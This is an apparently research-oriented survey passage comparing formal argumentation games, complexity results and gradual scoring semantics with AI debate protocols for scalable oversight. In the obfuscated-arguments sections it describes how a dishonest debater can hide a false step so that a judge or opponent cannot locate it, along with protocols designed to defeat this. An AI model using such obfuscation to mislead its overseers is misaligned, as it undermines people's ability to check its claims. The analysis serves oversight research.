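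One win in this game proves that the argument is in the grounded extension. Every argument in the extension has a winning strategy, but Alice still has to choose her replies well. She can do this reliably by numbering the arguments by their distance from the unattacked ones and always playing the available reply with the lowest number. If F is removed from the bridge dispute, C and E get 1, B and D get 2, and A gets 3. *Winning by Numbers* (Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher) relates this numbering to optimal play in classical game theory.

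Caminada has in mind users such as a doctor who wants to question a system's advice about a patient. He hypothesizes that such discussions would help people accept the system's conclusions, but says this still needs to be tested. The approach remains in use in *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025), which uses dialogues both to compute and to explain answers from knowledge bases that contain contradictions.

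### How AI debate differs

The comparison below uses the original 2018 design of AI debate.

| | Tree-based argument games | Caminada's discussion games | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may backtrack? | Either player, by opening a new line | Only the opponent | Neither, since switching arguments loses |
| How many branches do they play? | Every legal attack, with one successful reply to each | Every legal attack on what the proponent says, within one discussion | One |
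| What ends a line? | A player has no legal move | A player has no legal move, or the proponent repeats or contradicts herself where the rules forbid it | A debater gives up, or the debate reaches its length limit |
| Who pays for a pointless objection? | The proponent, who must answer it | The proponent, who must answer it | The opponent, who has used his only line |

When the players explore only one branch, the verdict depends on Bob's skill as well as Alice's, whereas in a discussion game only Alice has to play well. If Bob plays badly, he may fail to refute a false claim, which is the failure of soundness one would expect from Dung and Thang's result.

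Stopping also means something different in an argument game than in an AI debate. Bob stops in the game when the graph contains no further attack that he is allowed to make, whereas he stops in the debate when he doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing a holiday, Bali seems better than Alaska until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Her objection seems decisive until Bob mentions an expedited service that takes two weeks. The judge could have felt sure at either point, so they let the debate run until a debater resigns. However, what the judge can learn from a resignation depends on how well that debater knows the possible replies.

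The most practical difference may be the penalty for a pointless objection. Suppose the graph includes "the engineer looked tired" as an attack on A. In the older games, Bob can raise it, hear the answer and go on to D without penalty. In AI debate, he would lose by raising it, even if D would have won. This discourages padding, which is useful when a human judge has limited time, but it penalises an honest misjudgement just as severely. Caminada's game for stable semantics goes to the other extreme. Bob may ask about any argument that nobody has yet mentioned, even one unrelated to the dispute, and Alice must take a position on it. If he asks about an unrelated argument that attacks itself, she loses.

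A ban on repetition would be harder to enforce in AI debate than in a graph, where C is the same node each time Alice plays it. In ordinary language, she can cite "the diver's report" and later "an underwater inspection", and the judge has to notice that they are the same evidence. Bob can also disguise an old objection by rewording it.

### What carries over to invented arguments

The theorems for abstract graphs assume that the arguments and attacks are fixed before play begins. Modgil and Caminada think the games could run without a prebuilt graph, provided it is well understood what counts as an attack between any two arguments. That is a demanding condition for AI debate. When Alice answers D with an invoice, the judge must decide whether the invoice is genuine and whether it covers this report. If the judge accepts a forgery, Alice makes the last move and wins under the rules, although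 A should be rejected.

A formal definition of attack can also be too narrow. Caminada points out that the definition in ASPIC+ can let one person argue for a claim but prevent the other from replying with an argument for its negation, even a justified one. An open debate avoids this restriction by letting the judge decide what counts as a reply, but the judge may be wrong.

Some dialogue systems let the players invent arguments. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* reviews dialogues in which agents argue from their private beliefs and from a public record of what both have asserted. If the players make every legal argument that the record supports, a claim wins exactly when it is justified in the graph built from that record. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni also prove a formal connection between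 dialogues and argumentation semantics, using debate trees that form as the agents speak.

These results are closer to AI debate because the graph grows during play, but Modgil's guarantee covers only what the players have said. If Bob keeps quiet about a payment by the builder, A can win a dialogue that meets every condition of the theorem. Caminada's rule that Bob must keep asking until he runs out of questions has the same limit, since nobody can make him ask about a payment that only he knows of.

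Some of the rules could still be useful without a fixed graph. A debate could let Bob return to Alice's earlier claims and hold her to everything she has said, which would expose the contradiction about the sonar survey whenever Bob raised both objections. These rules would also make debates longer, because debates would no longer follow a single line of argument.

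## How hard a verdict is to compute and to check

Rules that let Bob return to earlier claims make a dispute longer, which adds to the judge's work. Once the graph is complete, someone has to compute which arguments stand. Someone also has to read the graph, which can be much bigger than any single exchange. For example, if every claim has 5 possible replies and the replies continue for 6 levels, the tree has 5⁶ = 15,625 leaves, while one path through it has 6 moves. Someone must also decide whether each leaf is true and whether each link is really an attack or support. The theory of argumentation complexity measures only the work of computing the verdict, taking the graph and its links as given.

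### Computing the verdict on a finished graph

Five complexity classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, for example in about n² steps for a graph with n arguments.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take far longer.
- coNP is the same with "no" in place of "yes".
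- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains problems with two layers of search. Σ₂ problems have the form "there is an x such that for every y …", and Π₂ problems the form "for every x there is a y …", with a quick check at the end.
- PSPACE, the class that debate covers under perfect play, limits memory to a polynomial amount but sets no limit on time. Here the number of layers can grow with the input.

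A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe these classes all differ, but nobody has proved it. The table follows *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* (2011). The result for grounded semantics comes from the paper's entry for complete semantics, since an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when it is in every complete extension.

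| Is A in … | Class | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| the grounded extension? | P-complete | No search, because labels spread outwards from the unattacked arguments |
| at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete | Finding a side to take in each open conflict |
| at least one stable extension? | NP-complete | The same search |
| every stable extension? | coNP-complete | Ruling out every choice that leaves A out |
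| every preferred extension? | Π₂-complete | The same, but confirming that a rival set is as large as possible takes a search of its own |
| any of these, if the graph has no cycles? | P | One pass from the leaves to the root |

Suppose the bridge dispute had 20 pairs of contradictory reports, like the diver's and the sonar survey, and A also faced a long list of objections, each answerable by several of the reports. Alice has to search for a way to back one report in every pair that leaves no objection unanswered, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose. This is another form of the satisfiability problem of logic, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

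In *A QBF-based Formalization of Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Arieli and Caminada translate in the other direction, from graphs into logical formulas. A is in every stable extension exactly when it follows from the resulting formula. For preferred semantics, they add a "for all" quantifier over rival labellings to rule out a larger one. Credulous acceptance does not need this quantifier because any admissible set that contains A can be expanded into a preferred extension, so Alice never has to show that her set is the largest possible.

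Acceptance can also be decided in polynomial time on some graphs with cycles, namely those with no even-length cycle and those where all attacks are mutual. The hard cases combine even cycles, such as two reports that contradict each other, with one-way objections.

All this assumes a finite graph. If debaters can keep adding arguments forever, even the grounded extension can become impossible to compute. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) studies infinite graphs in which each argument has finitely many attackers. On these graphs, an algorithm can confirm that an argument is in the grounded extension, but no algorithm can always detect that an argument is not in it.

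### What solvers manage in practice

NP-completeness concerns the hardest graphs of each size, and working programs do much better than it might suggest. Research groups compare their solvers at the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA). The latest edition ran in 2025, and *ICCMA 2025* (Wallner, 2026) announced the final results in February 2026.

*Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner) describes a test set of 322 graphs, each with at least 100 arguments and a 20-minute time limit. For each graph, a solver scores its running time in seconds, or 2,400 if it fails. The solver mu-toksia came first in both preferred tasks, averaging 88 for credulous acceptance and 127 for sceptical acceptance. Those averages allow at most 11 and 17 failures, even if it solved every other graph instantly.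 It therefore solved at least 305 of the 322 graphs for sceptical acceptance, which is the Π₂-complete task. Approximate solvers, which had one minute and were not required to be correct, came close on the same task, with the best giving 306 correct answers.

Solvers did worse when they had to start from rules and assumptions instead of a ready-made graph. On these tasks, the best program may have failed on as many as 45 of 320 sceptical preferred problems, although developers had crafted some of them to be hard. Many of the graphs in the main test came from artificial generators, so the scores don't transfer directly to debates. Still, a debate graph with a few hundred arguments is unlikely to be too hard for these programs, and a plain tree can be evaluated without a solver.

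### How long a dispute can last

A computed verdict alone doesn't give a judge the reasons for it. If A is in some preferred extension, Alice can prove this briefly by naming an admissible set that contains A, which has no more members than the graph has arguments. If A is in none, Bob generally has no proof that short. If he always had one, NP and coNP would be equal.

Dunne and Bench-Capon studied the length of disputes in which each player answers the other's latest argument and can back up to try another line. They proved that, on some graphs, showing that an argument has no defence takes a number of moves exponential in the size of the graph. This is probably because a player may have to try many lines. With the 20 pairs of reports, Alice backs one combination, Bob finds an objection it leaves open, and she withdraws it and backs another. In the worst case, they repeat this for a large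 share of the million combinations.

Caminada's discussion game for preferred semantics stays short because Alice gets only one attempt. Her defeat therefore proves little, since she may have backed the wrong report.

### Why a single path can settle so much

AI debate keeps the exchange short by following one path, and under perfect play this loses no accuracy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) explains the power of debate with a halving method from older proofs about PSPACE. The method works like the prime-counting debate, but it halves the steps of a computation. Suppose an algorithm runs for 2²⁰ steps and Alice claims it ends in "yes". She states what its memory contains at the halfway point, Bob picks the half he says is faulty, and after 20 such rounds the judge checks a single step.

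An algorithm with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, but halving that number polynomially many times reduces it to one. Debate with a polynomial-time judge can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE. It cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can find the winner by exploring the debate tree one path at a time and reusing the same memory for each.

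Some of the steps can be questions to a person, such as whether a study has a serious flaw, and the judge still only has to ask about the step in dispute. Allowing such questions is an advantage over interactive proofs, in which a single powerful system tries to convince a weak checker. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that such proofs also cover PSPACE, but that this result no longer holds when the computation consults a black box such as human judgement. The result holds again if the system has an opponent.

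The judge also needs to read little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits that the judge must inspect. For any problem that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For a function that a circuit of s gates can compute, it is at most log s + 3, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

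So debate removes the need to read the whole computation, provided that Bob knows which half is wrong. To find out, he may have to run the whole computation himself, which no real system can do if it is exponentially long.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose doubly-efficient debate, which drops the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. In its simplest form, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the reasoning has T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however large T is. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

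However, Alice has to produce a complete argument that a person could in principle check from end to end. In the tree with 5 replies and 6 levels, she would write out all 15,625 leaves so that the judge could read one. For longer arguments, revealing only the branches that Bob asks about would take much less work, but it makes obfuscated arguments possible.

For example, the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that x, the product of two very large primes, is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the candidate factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor x to say which. If he picks an interval and Alice divides it, and they keep repeating this, he will most likely end at a number that isn't a factor. In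 the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, by contrast, Bob could count the primes in each half and see where Alice had gone wrong.

If only one of 15,625 leaves is false and Bob chooses at random, he finds it once in 15,625 debates on average, which is far too rarely to train anyone. Obfuscation also arose in Beth Barnes's earlier debate experiments, without anyone using number theory to construct it.

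### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. He no longer needs to find the flaw, only to give reasonable odds on where it might be. They first presented the design in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, states a probability that the answer is "yes".
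2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for all the combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the main claim would then be true. It compares the result with the probability that he gave the main claim. Alice gains if the difference lies in the direction she predicted and loses if it lies in the other.
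5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

The stakes rise at every level, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late recovers whatever she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into five subclaims that would all have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says just that, which gives each subclaim an 80% chance of being true. His odds agree with his earlier view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She picks a subclaim and says that 80% is too low. If a human now settles it, she gains 0.2 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.8 when it is false. On average this comes to

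(0.8 × 0.2) − (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.

Her obfuscation has earned her nothing, and Bob never had to find the error.

The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and rests on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that he doesn't know which. This makes the main claim certainly false by his account, yet it puts each subclaim at 99%, so Alice can convict him of an error of only 0.01. To avoid such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her argument to be stable. A division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

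P(the answer to the main claim changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

With 100 necessary subclaims, ρ is 100. A majority is much more robust to errors. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies (a sixth of all studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, her average reward in a debate with d levels of subclaims is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. For any given Alice, some Bob with somewhat more computing power than she has can keep her average reward close to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does better by answering honestly. When an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but Bob can still beat a false one.

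This guarantee has several weak points. Bob's workload grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims, a factor of 32,768 for five, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that needs access to the true answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not whether training would find him. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier version of the main theorem by defining stability in terms of each subclaim's separate probability.

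The debate design of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, because one wrong step invalidates a proof. They suggest giving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and keeping debate for fuzzier evidence. They also note that their design lacks the exchange of argument and counterargument found in the original proposal. In argument-graph terms, Alice builds a tree of supports, and Bob assigns numbers to it without adding any attacks.

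### Sampling where an error would matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Her answers must imply the main claim, or she loses. Bob then calculates how sensitive the argument is to errors. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues from that subclaim until a human judges a single leaf.

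Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. He makes the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the main claim weighs at least 1. This minimum total is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the stability number ρ. Bob then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice is lying about the main claim, her false answers weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

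Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim and that a majority decides. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, so the sensitivity ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. If her conclusion is wrong, Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a bad paper at random. If she says instead that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one mistake is enough to overturn her conclusion, so ρ is 50 and she loses under any reasonable limit on ρ.

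A tree with three levels and 99 subclaims per claim has 970,299 leaves. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so about 190 debates would expose it with 95% confidence. In a tree with six levels where every claim needs all 5 of its subclaims, ρ is 5 and the chance is 1 in 15,625. That tree has 15,625 leaves, so the protocol saves nothing over reading all of them.

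This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question separately, and because honesty is the best strategy for either debater whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need an opinion about which subclaims are true. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only put questions to human judges and uses no information about how they reach their answers. On any argument whose steps all have sensitivity of at least ρ, and whose leaves are all different questions, a reliable check needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements. Checking with fewer would require Alice to find sturdier arguments, or designers to learn something about human judgement that they can exploit.

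An argument may not need an opponent if its result would survive errors in a small fraction ε of the human answers. Chen and colleagues construct proofs with a single system for computations of this kind. The number of answers to spot-check is on the order of 1/ε, multiplied by the number of stages if later questions depend on earlier answers. Their method requires everyone to fix the computation in advance, whereas in a debate Alice can divide her claim as she goes.

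### Many small checks or one large one

All of these protocols treat the human answer at a leaf as correct, or at least as the standard of correctness. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead let the person make mistakes. A language model defends a claim, and a person runs checks on it, rejecting the claim at the first failure and accepting it after enough passes. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and c the chance that the person does carry it out properly. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most

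1 − c(1 − q),

and these bounds multiply over the checks. But a true claim has to survive every check too. If the model responds adequately with probability a, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives n checks is only (a × c)ⁿ. More checks give better protection against false claims and make it more likely that a slip sinks a true one.

Several small checks are more reliable than one full check when each is so much easier that the gain in reliability outweighs the added chances of error. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a person checking the product of two matrices. They require at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one. Multiplying the matrices by hand is an exact check, but they assume that the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product. The person could instead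 run five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product half the time. For the same total effort, these tests reduce the risk to 3.3% and accept a right product at least 91.1% of the time.

The comparison depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is, which nobody has yet measured with people. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it meets both targets and does better than the small tests on true claims.

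Relying on small checks can also be unworkable. Suppose an organiser checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements, picking one at random for each check, and compares the entries correctly 90% of the time. If the schedule fails only one requirement, the organiser needs more than 300 checks to cut the risk of accepting it to 5%. After that many checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a perfect schedule is practically zero.

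A weak judge may gain nothing from asking questions. Zhang and colleagues report simulations on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, in which one language model defended its answers and a smaller one challenged them. In one pairing, the smaller model accepted 32% of the false initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of the true ones. However, it chose its own challenges and ran none of the prescribed checks.

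The links between claims also need judging. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining subclaims, and a person must be able to see that a proposed division fits the rule. Someone could check every pier of the bridge correctly and still be wrong about the bridge if the flood had damaged the deck.

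## Scoring arguments by degree

Someone who checks an invoice or a diver's report often ends up fairly sure of it but not certain, and Dung's rules cannot record this. They also let a trivial objection defeat a claim if nobody answers it, and they cannot represent support, so a second diver who agreed with the first would not help Alice. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues, 2016) points out that two levels of acceptance can be too few for a web debate with many arguments. A gradual semantics instead gives each argument a number, usually between 0 and 1, and lets a weak argument count for less than a strong one.

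### From base strength to final strength

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and a function τ that gives every argument a base strength from 0 to 1. The base strength is how convincing the argument is before anyone considers its attackers and supporters. The semantics then computes each argument's final strength, σ. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) separates the two steps that most semantics use to do this. An aggregation function combines the final strengths of the attackers and supporters into one number, and an influence function uses that number to raise or lower the argument's strength from its base value. On a tree, the calculation starts at the leaves, which keep their base strengths, and reaches the root in one pass.

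The h-categoriser, which Besnard and Hunter published in 2001, handles only attacks. Libman, Oren and Yun (2024), in *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory*, give the version with base strengths:

σ(a) = τ(a) / (1 + Σ σ(x)),

where x runs over the attackers of a. One attacker at full strength halves the score, and two cut it to a third.

DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate, also handles supports. (In its predecessor, QuAD, adding a supporter of almost no strength could make the score jump.) Let x run over the attackers and y over the supporters, and let

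p = Π(1 − σ(x)) − Π(1 − σ(y)),

where an empty product equals 1. Then

σ(a) = τ(a) × (1 + p) if p ≤ 0,
σ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × p if p > 0.

If an argument has only attackers, this reduces to τ(a) × Π(1 − σ(x)). Each attacker removes a fraction of the remaining score equal to its own strength, so an attacker of strength 0.25 removes a quarter.

The quadratic energy model adds strengths up instead of multiplying them. With e = Σ σ(y) − Σ σ(x) and h = e² / (1 + e²),

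σ(a) = τ(a) × (1 − h) if e ≤ 0,
σ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × h if e > 0.

Because of the squaring, a small surplus of attack or support barely moves the score. A surplus of 0.1 gives h = 0.01, while a surplus of 1 gives h = 0.5.

All three formulas combine whether an objection is true with whether it matters, which a judge may want to score separately. Edge weights make this possible. Each link gets a weight from 0 to 1, and the formula multiplies the attacker's or supporter's strength by that weight. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) interprets the base strength as prior belief in an argument and the edge weight as its relevance. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) similarly uses the base strength for the validity of the argument and the edge weight for the validity of the link. For example,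 the objection "The engineer looked tired" might have a base strength of 0.9, because everyone saw it, and an edge weight of 0.1. Under DF-QuAD, it would then lower A's score by 9%, compared with 90% without the weight.

### The bridge dispute in numbers

Take the original dispute, in which C answers B and E answers D, and give every argument a base strength of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, C and E stay at 0.5, since nothing attacks them. B and D each fall to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The score of A is then

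0.5 × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.281.

Without C and E, B and D would stay at 0.5 and A would end at 0.125, so the two replies more than double A's score. Under quadratic energy, with both replies included, B and D fall only to 0.4 and A ends at 0.305. The table gives the final strength of A in these cases and for two other base strengths.

| | h-categoriser | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
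| All five arguments, base strength 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| No replies (A, B and D only), base strength 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| All five arguments, base strength 0.8 | 0.424 | 0.564 | 0.410 |
| All five arguments, base strength 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

A is in the grounded extension, and Alice has answered every objection, yet all three scores in the first row are well below 0.5. This is partly because attacks can only lower a score and nothing in this graph supports A, so A can never score above its base strength. If the judge starts A at 0.5 and requires more than 0.5 to accept it, Alice cannot win, whatever Bob argues. The scores fall further because Alice's replies, C and E, have a strength of 0.5 and so only partly defeat B and D.

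Drawing the graph differently can remove the ceiling. If C also supports A, as it reasonably could, A's score rises to 0.531 under DF-QuAD but reaches only 0.459 under quadratic energy. With a cut-off of 0.5, the verdict now depends on which formula the judge uses.

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of the formulas disagreeing. A claim about AI and jobs has a base strength of 0.5, one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final score is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics. The paper also reports 0.62 for a fourth formula, but that formula as stated gives 0.35, so all four scores are below 0.5. The choice of formula may matter less in some applications. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for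 Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, a 2024 paper on checking claims with language models, quadratic energy performed only slightly worse than DF-QuAD.

### Should an answered objection still count?

Under grounded semantics, defeating D fully reinstates A, leaving it as secure as if Bob had never mentioned the builder. Under the scoring formulas, an answered objection usually still lowers a claim's score. Bonzon and colleagues propose a test for this, called "Attack vs Full Defense". In a graph without cycles, a claim whose every line of attack ends in a successful defence should rank above a claim with a single unanswered attacker. Grounded semantics passes this test, but the h-categoriser fails it, even in its original form, where every unattacked argument scores 1. A claim with three answered objections gets 1/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.4, while a claim with one unanswered objection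 gets 0.5.

This gives Bob a reason to add objections even if they can be answered. If every base strength is 0.5, each answered objection multiplies A's score under DF-QuAD by 0.75, so ten of them reduce it from 0.5 to 0.028.

Still, a judge who has doubts should not fully reinstate A. If the invoice has an even chance of being forged, the allegation about the builder may still hold, and a judge who reported full confidence in A would be overconfident. If there are ten separate doubts of this size, A should probably score very low.

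A debate judge should want doubt to come from the replies, not from the formula. A reply the judge has verified should cancel the objection it answers, and a reply the judge half believes should cancel it in part. DF-QuAD does this. When every base strength is 1, as in the last row of the table, B and D fall to 0 and A keeps its full score, and on any tree of attacks the formula then gives the same verdicts as Dung's semantics. Under the h-categoriser and quadratic energy, an objection with a base strength of 1 keeps half its strength even when the reply to it has a strength of 1. The padding problem remains, but it now clearly comes from giving a trivial complaint the same base strength of 0.5 as a serious one.

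### Two kinds of probability

A score of 0.281 looks like a probability, and there are two approaches in probabilistic argumentation to what it could be the probability of. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) describes both. In the constellations approach, the uncertainty is about the graph, for instance about which arguments another person knows of. In the epistemic approach, the graph is fixed and the uncertainty is about how far to believe each argument.

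Li, Oren and Norman (2012), in *Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, attach probabilities to arguments and to the attacks between them. To find the probability that A is accepted, one lists every possible graph, applies an ordinary semantics such as grounded to each, and adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which A is accepted. Suppose A, B and D are certainly present, and C and E are each present with probability 0.5, independently. The four possible graphs are equally likely, and A is in the grounded extension only when both replies, C and E, are present, so its probability of acceptance is 0.25.

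DF-QuAD gives the same 0.25 if the base strengths are set to these probabilities, and the results match on every tree with only attacks. In such a tree, an argument is present and accepted exactly when it is present and none of its attackers is accepted. Since the branches are independent, their probabilities multiply as in the DF-QuAD formula. So 0.281 is the probability that A is present and accepted when each of the five arguments has an independent 0.5 chance of being present.

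The match depends on that independence. Suppose one county clerk supplied both the diver's report and the invoice, so either both are good or both are worthless. A's chance of acceptance is then 0.5, but a judge who ran DF-QuAD on the same tree would still get 0.25. This error is likely to be common because debaters' arguments often share a source. A judge who listed the possible graphs would avoid it, but Alfano and colleagues note that the number of graphs can grow exponentially, whereas a gradual semantics needs only linear time on a graph without cycles.

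A probability of acceptance also has to be read with care, because an argument that is not accepted may be undecided rather than rejected. Hunter (2022) works through a case with two arguments that attack each other and a third that attacks the second. The first is always present, while the second and third are each present half the time, independently. Under grounded semantics, the first argument has a 0.75 chance of acceptance and the second has none. In the remaining quarter of cases, the second argument is present without the third, and the first two are both undecided.

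*Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* (Hunter and Thimm, 2014) illustrates the epistemic approach with someone watching a debate on television. She hears the arguments but cannot add any, and she may disbelieve one even though nobody on the programme attacked it. Her position is close to that of a judge in an AI debate. She believes an argument if she gives it a probability above 0.5 and disbelieves it if the probability is lower. Assigning probabilities also lets her resolve the loop of three witnesses who accuse one another of lying. If she trusts the first and not the others, she can accept his testimony alone, even though no admissible set contains only that testimony.

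Her beliefs should still fit the graph, and Hunter and Thimm study several constraints that would make them fit:

- Coherence: if x attacks a, then P(a) ≤ 1 − P(x).
- Foundation: an argument with no attackers has probability 1.
- Semi-optimism: if a has attackers, then P(a) ≥ 1 − Σ P(x), where x runs over them.

Every complete labelling meets all three constraints if "in" counts as a probability of 1, "undecided" as 0.5 and "out" as 0. In the bridge example, the three together require her to give A a probability of 1. If she drops foundation and gives C and E 0.7 each, coherence and semi-optimism together require B and D to be exactly 0.3. A can then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, so the constraints don't determine whether she believes it. A range is less convenient than a single score, but it arguably reflects the available information better, because the graph doesn't show how the two objections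 overlap.

Later work made both approaches more flexible. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2018) allows arguments to support as well as attack each other, and lets the user write the constraints. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) combines the two kinds of uncertainty, since a judge can be unsure both which graph is the real one and what to believe within it.

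### Comparing the formulas

Researchers compare the many available formulas by principles that a sensible formula should satisfy. The simplest is stability, which requires that an argument with no attackers or supporters keep its base strength. A formula can easily violate this principle by accident. The scoring method in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) passes every score through a logistic function, so an isolated argument with a base strength of 0 ends at 0.5, and one with a base strength of 1 ends at 0.73.

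Balance extends the idea to arguments whose attackers and supporters are equally strong and should therefore cancel out. Monotonicity requires that strengthening an attacker never helps its target and strengthening a supporter never hurts it. Yin and colleagues show that DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and two other common formulas satisfy monotonicity on graphs without cycles, as long as only one path leads from the changed argument to the target. An argument that reaches the target by two paths, attacking it on one and defending it on the other, can raise or lower the target's score.

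Researchers disagree more about how much the number of attackers should matter. The principle of cardinality precedence always ranks the argument with more direct attackers lower, while quality precedence does the same to the argument with the strongest single attacker. Bonzon and colleagues list these principles as incompatible, and the three formulas above compromise between them. Under DF-QuAD, two attackers of strength 0.25 lower an argument's strength less than one of strength 0.5, but three lower it more. How a formula weighs the number of attackers against their strength can reverse a ranking. In an example that Libman and colleagues reuse, the argument with the highest initial weight in a four-argument graph ranks first if only the strongest attacker counts, second under the h-categoriser, and last under a formula that gives priority to the number of attackers.

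Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, shows that the formulas can give the same claim very different scores. When a claim and all its attackers have a base strength of 0.9, quadratic energy lowers the claim's score to about 0.5 with one attacker and about 0.01 with ten. Under the Euler-based semantics, the score never falls below 0.81, however many attackers there are. Potyka says a semantics should be open-minded, meaning that enough evidence can bring a score arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. This property is useful but also risky for a debate judge, because ten attackers may be the same objection worded ten ways.

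DF-QuAD has its own weakness at the top of the scale. If a claim has one supporter of strength 1, the second product in the formula is 0, so p cannot be negative and no number of attackers can push the claim below its base strength. Alfano and colleagues give the case of two attackers and one supporter, all at 1, where the claim stays at 1. Alice could therefore protect her claim from all of Bob's attacks with one support that the judge considers certain, even a trivial one. Edge weights below 1 would prevent this.

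Alfano and colleagues also object to formulas that add up strengths. Under quadratic energy, a claim with seven attackers and five supporters gets the same score as one with two attackers and no supporters, which is 0.2 if every base strength is 1. They think the first claim is nearly balanced and propose dividing by the total attack and support, which raises its score to 0.9 in one version. This isn't clearly an improvement. If the twelve arguments are independent evidence of equal weight, then under ordinary probability theory, five on each side also cancel and two against remain. Their correction makes more sense when the arguments overlap.

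### Scores that never settle

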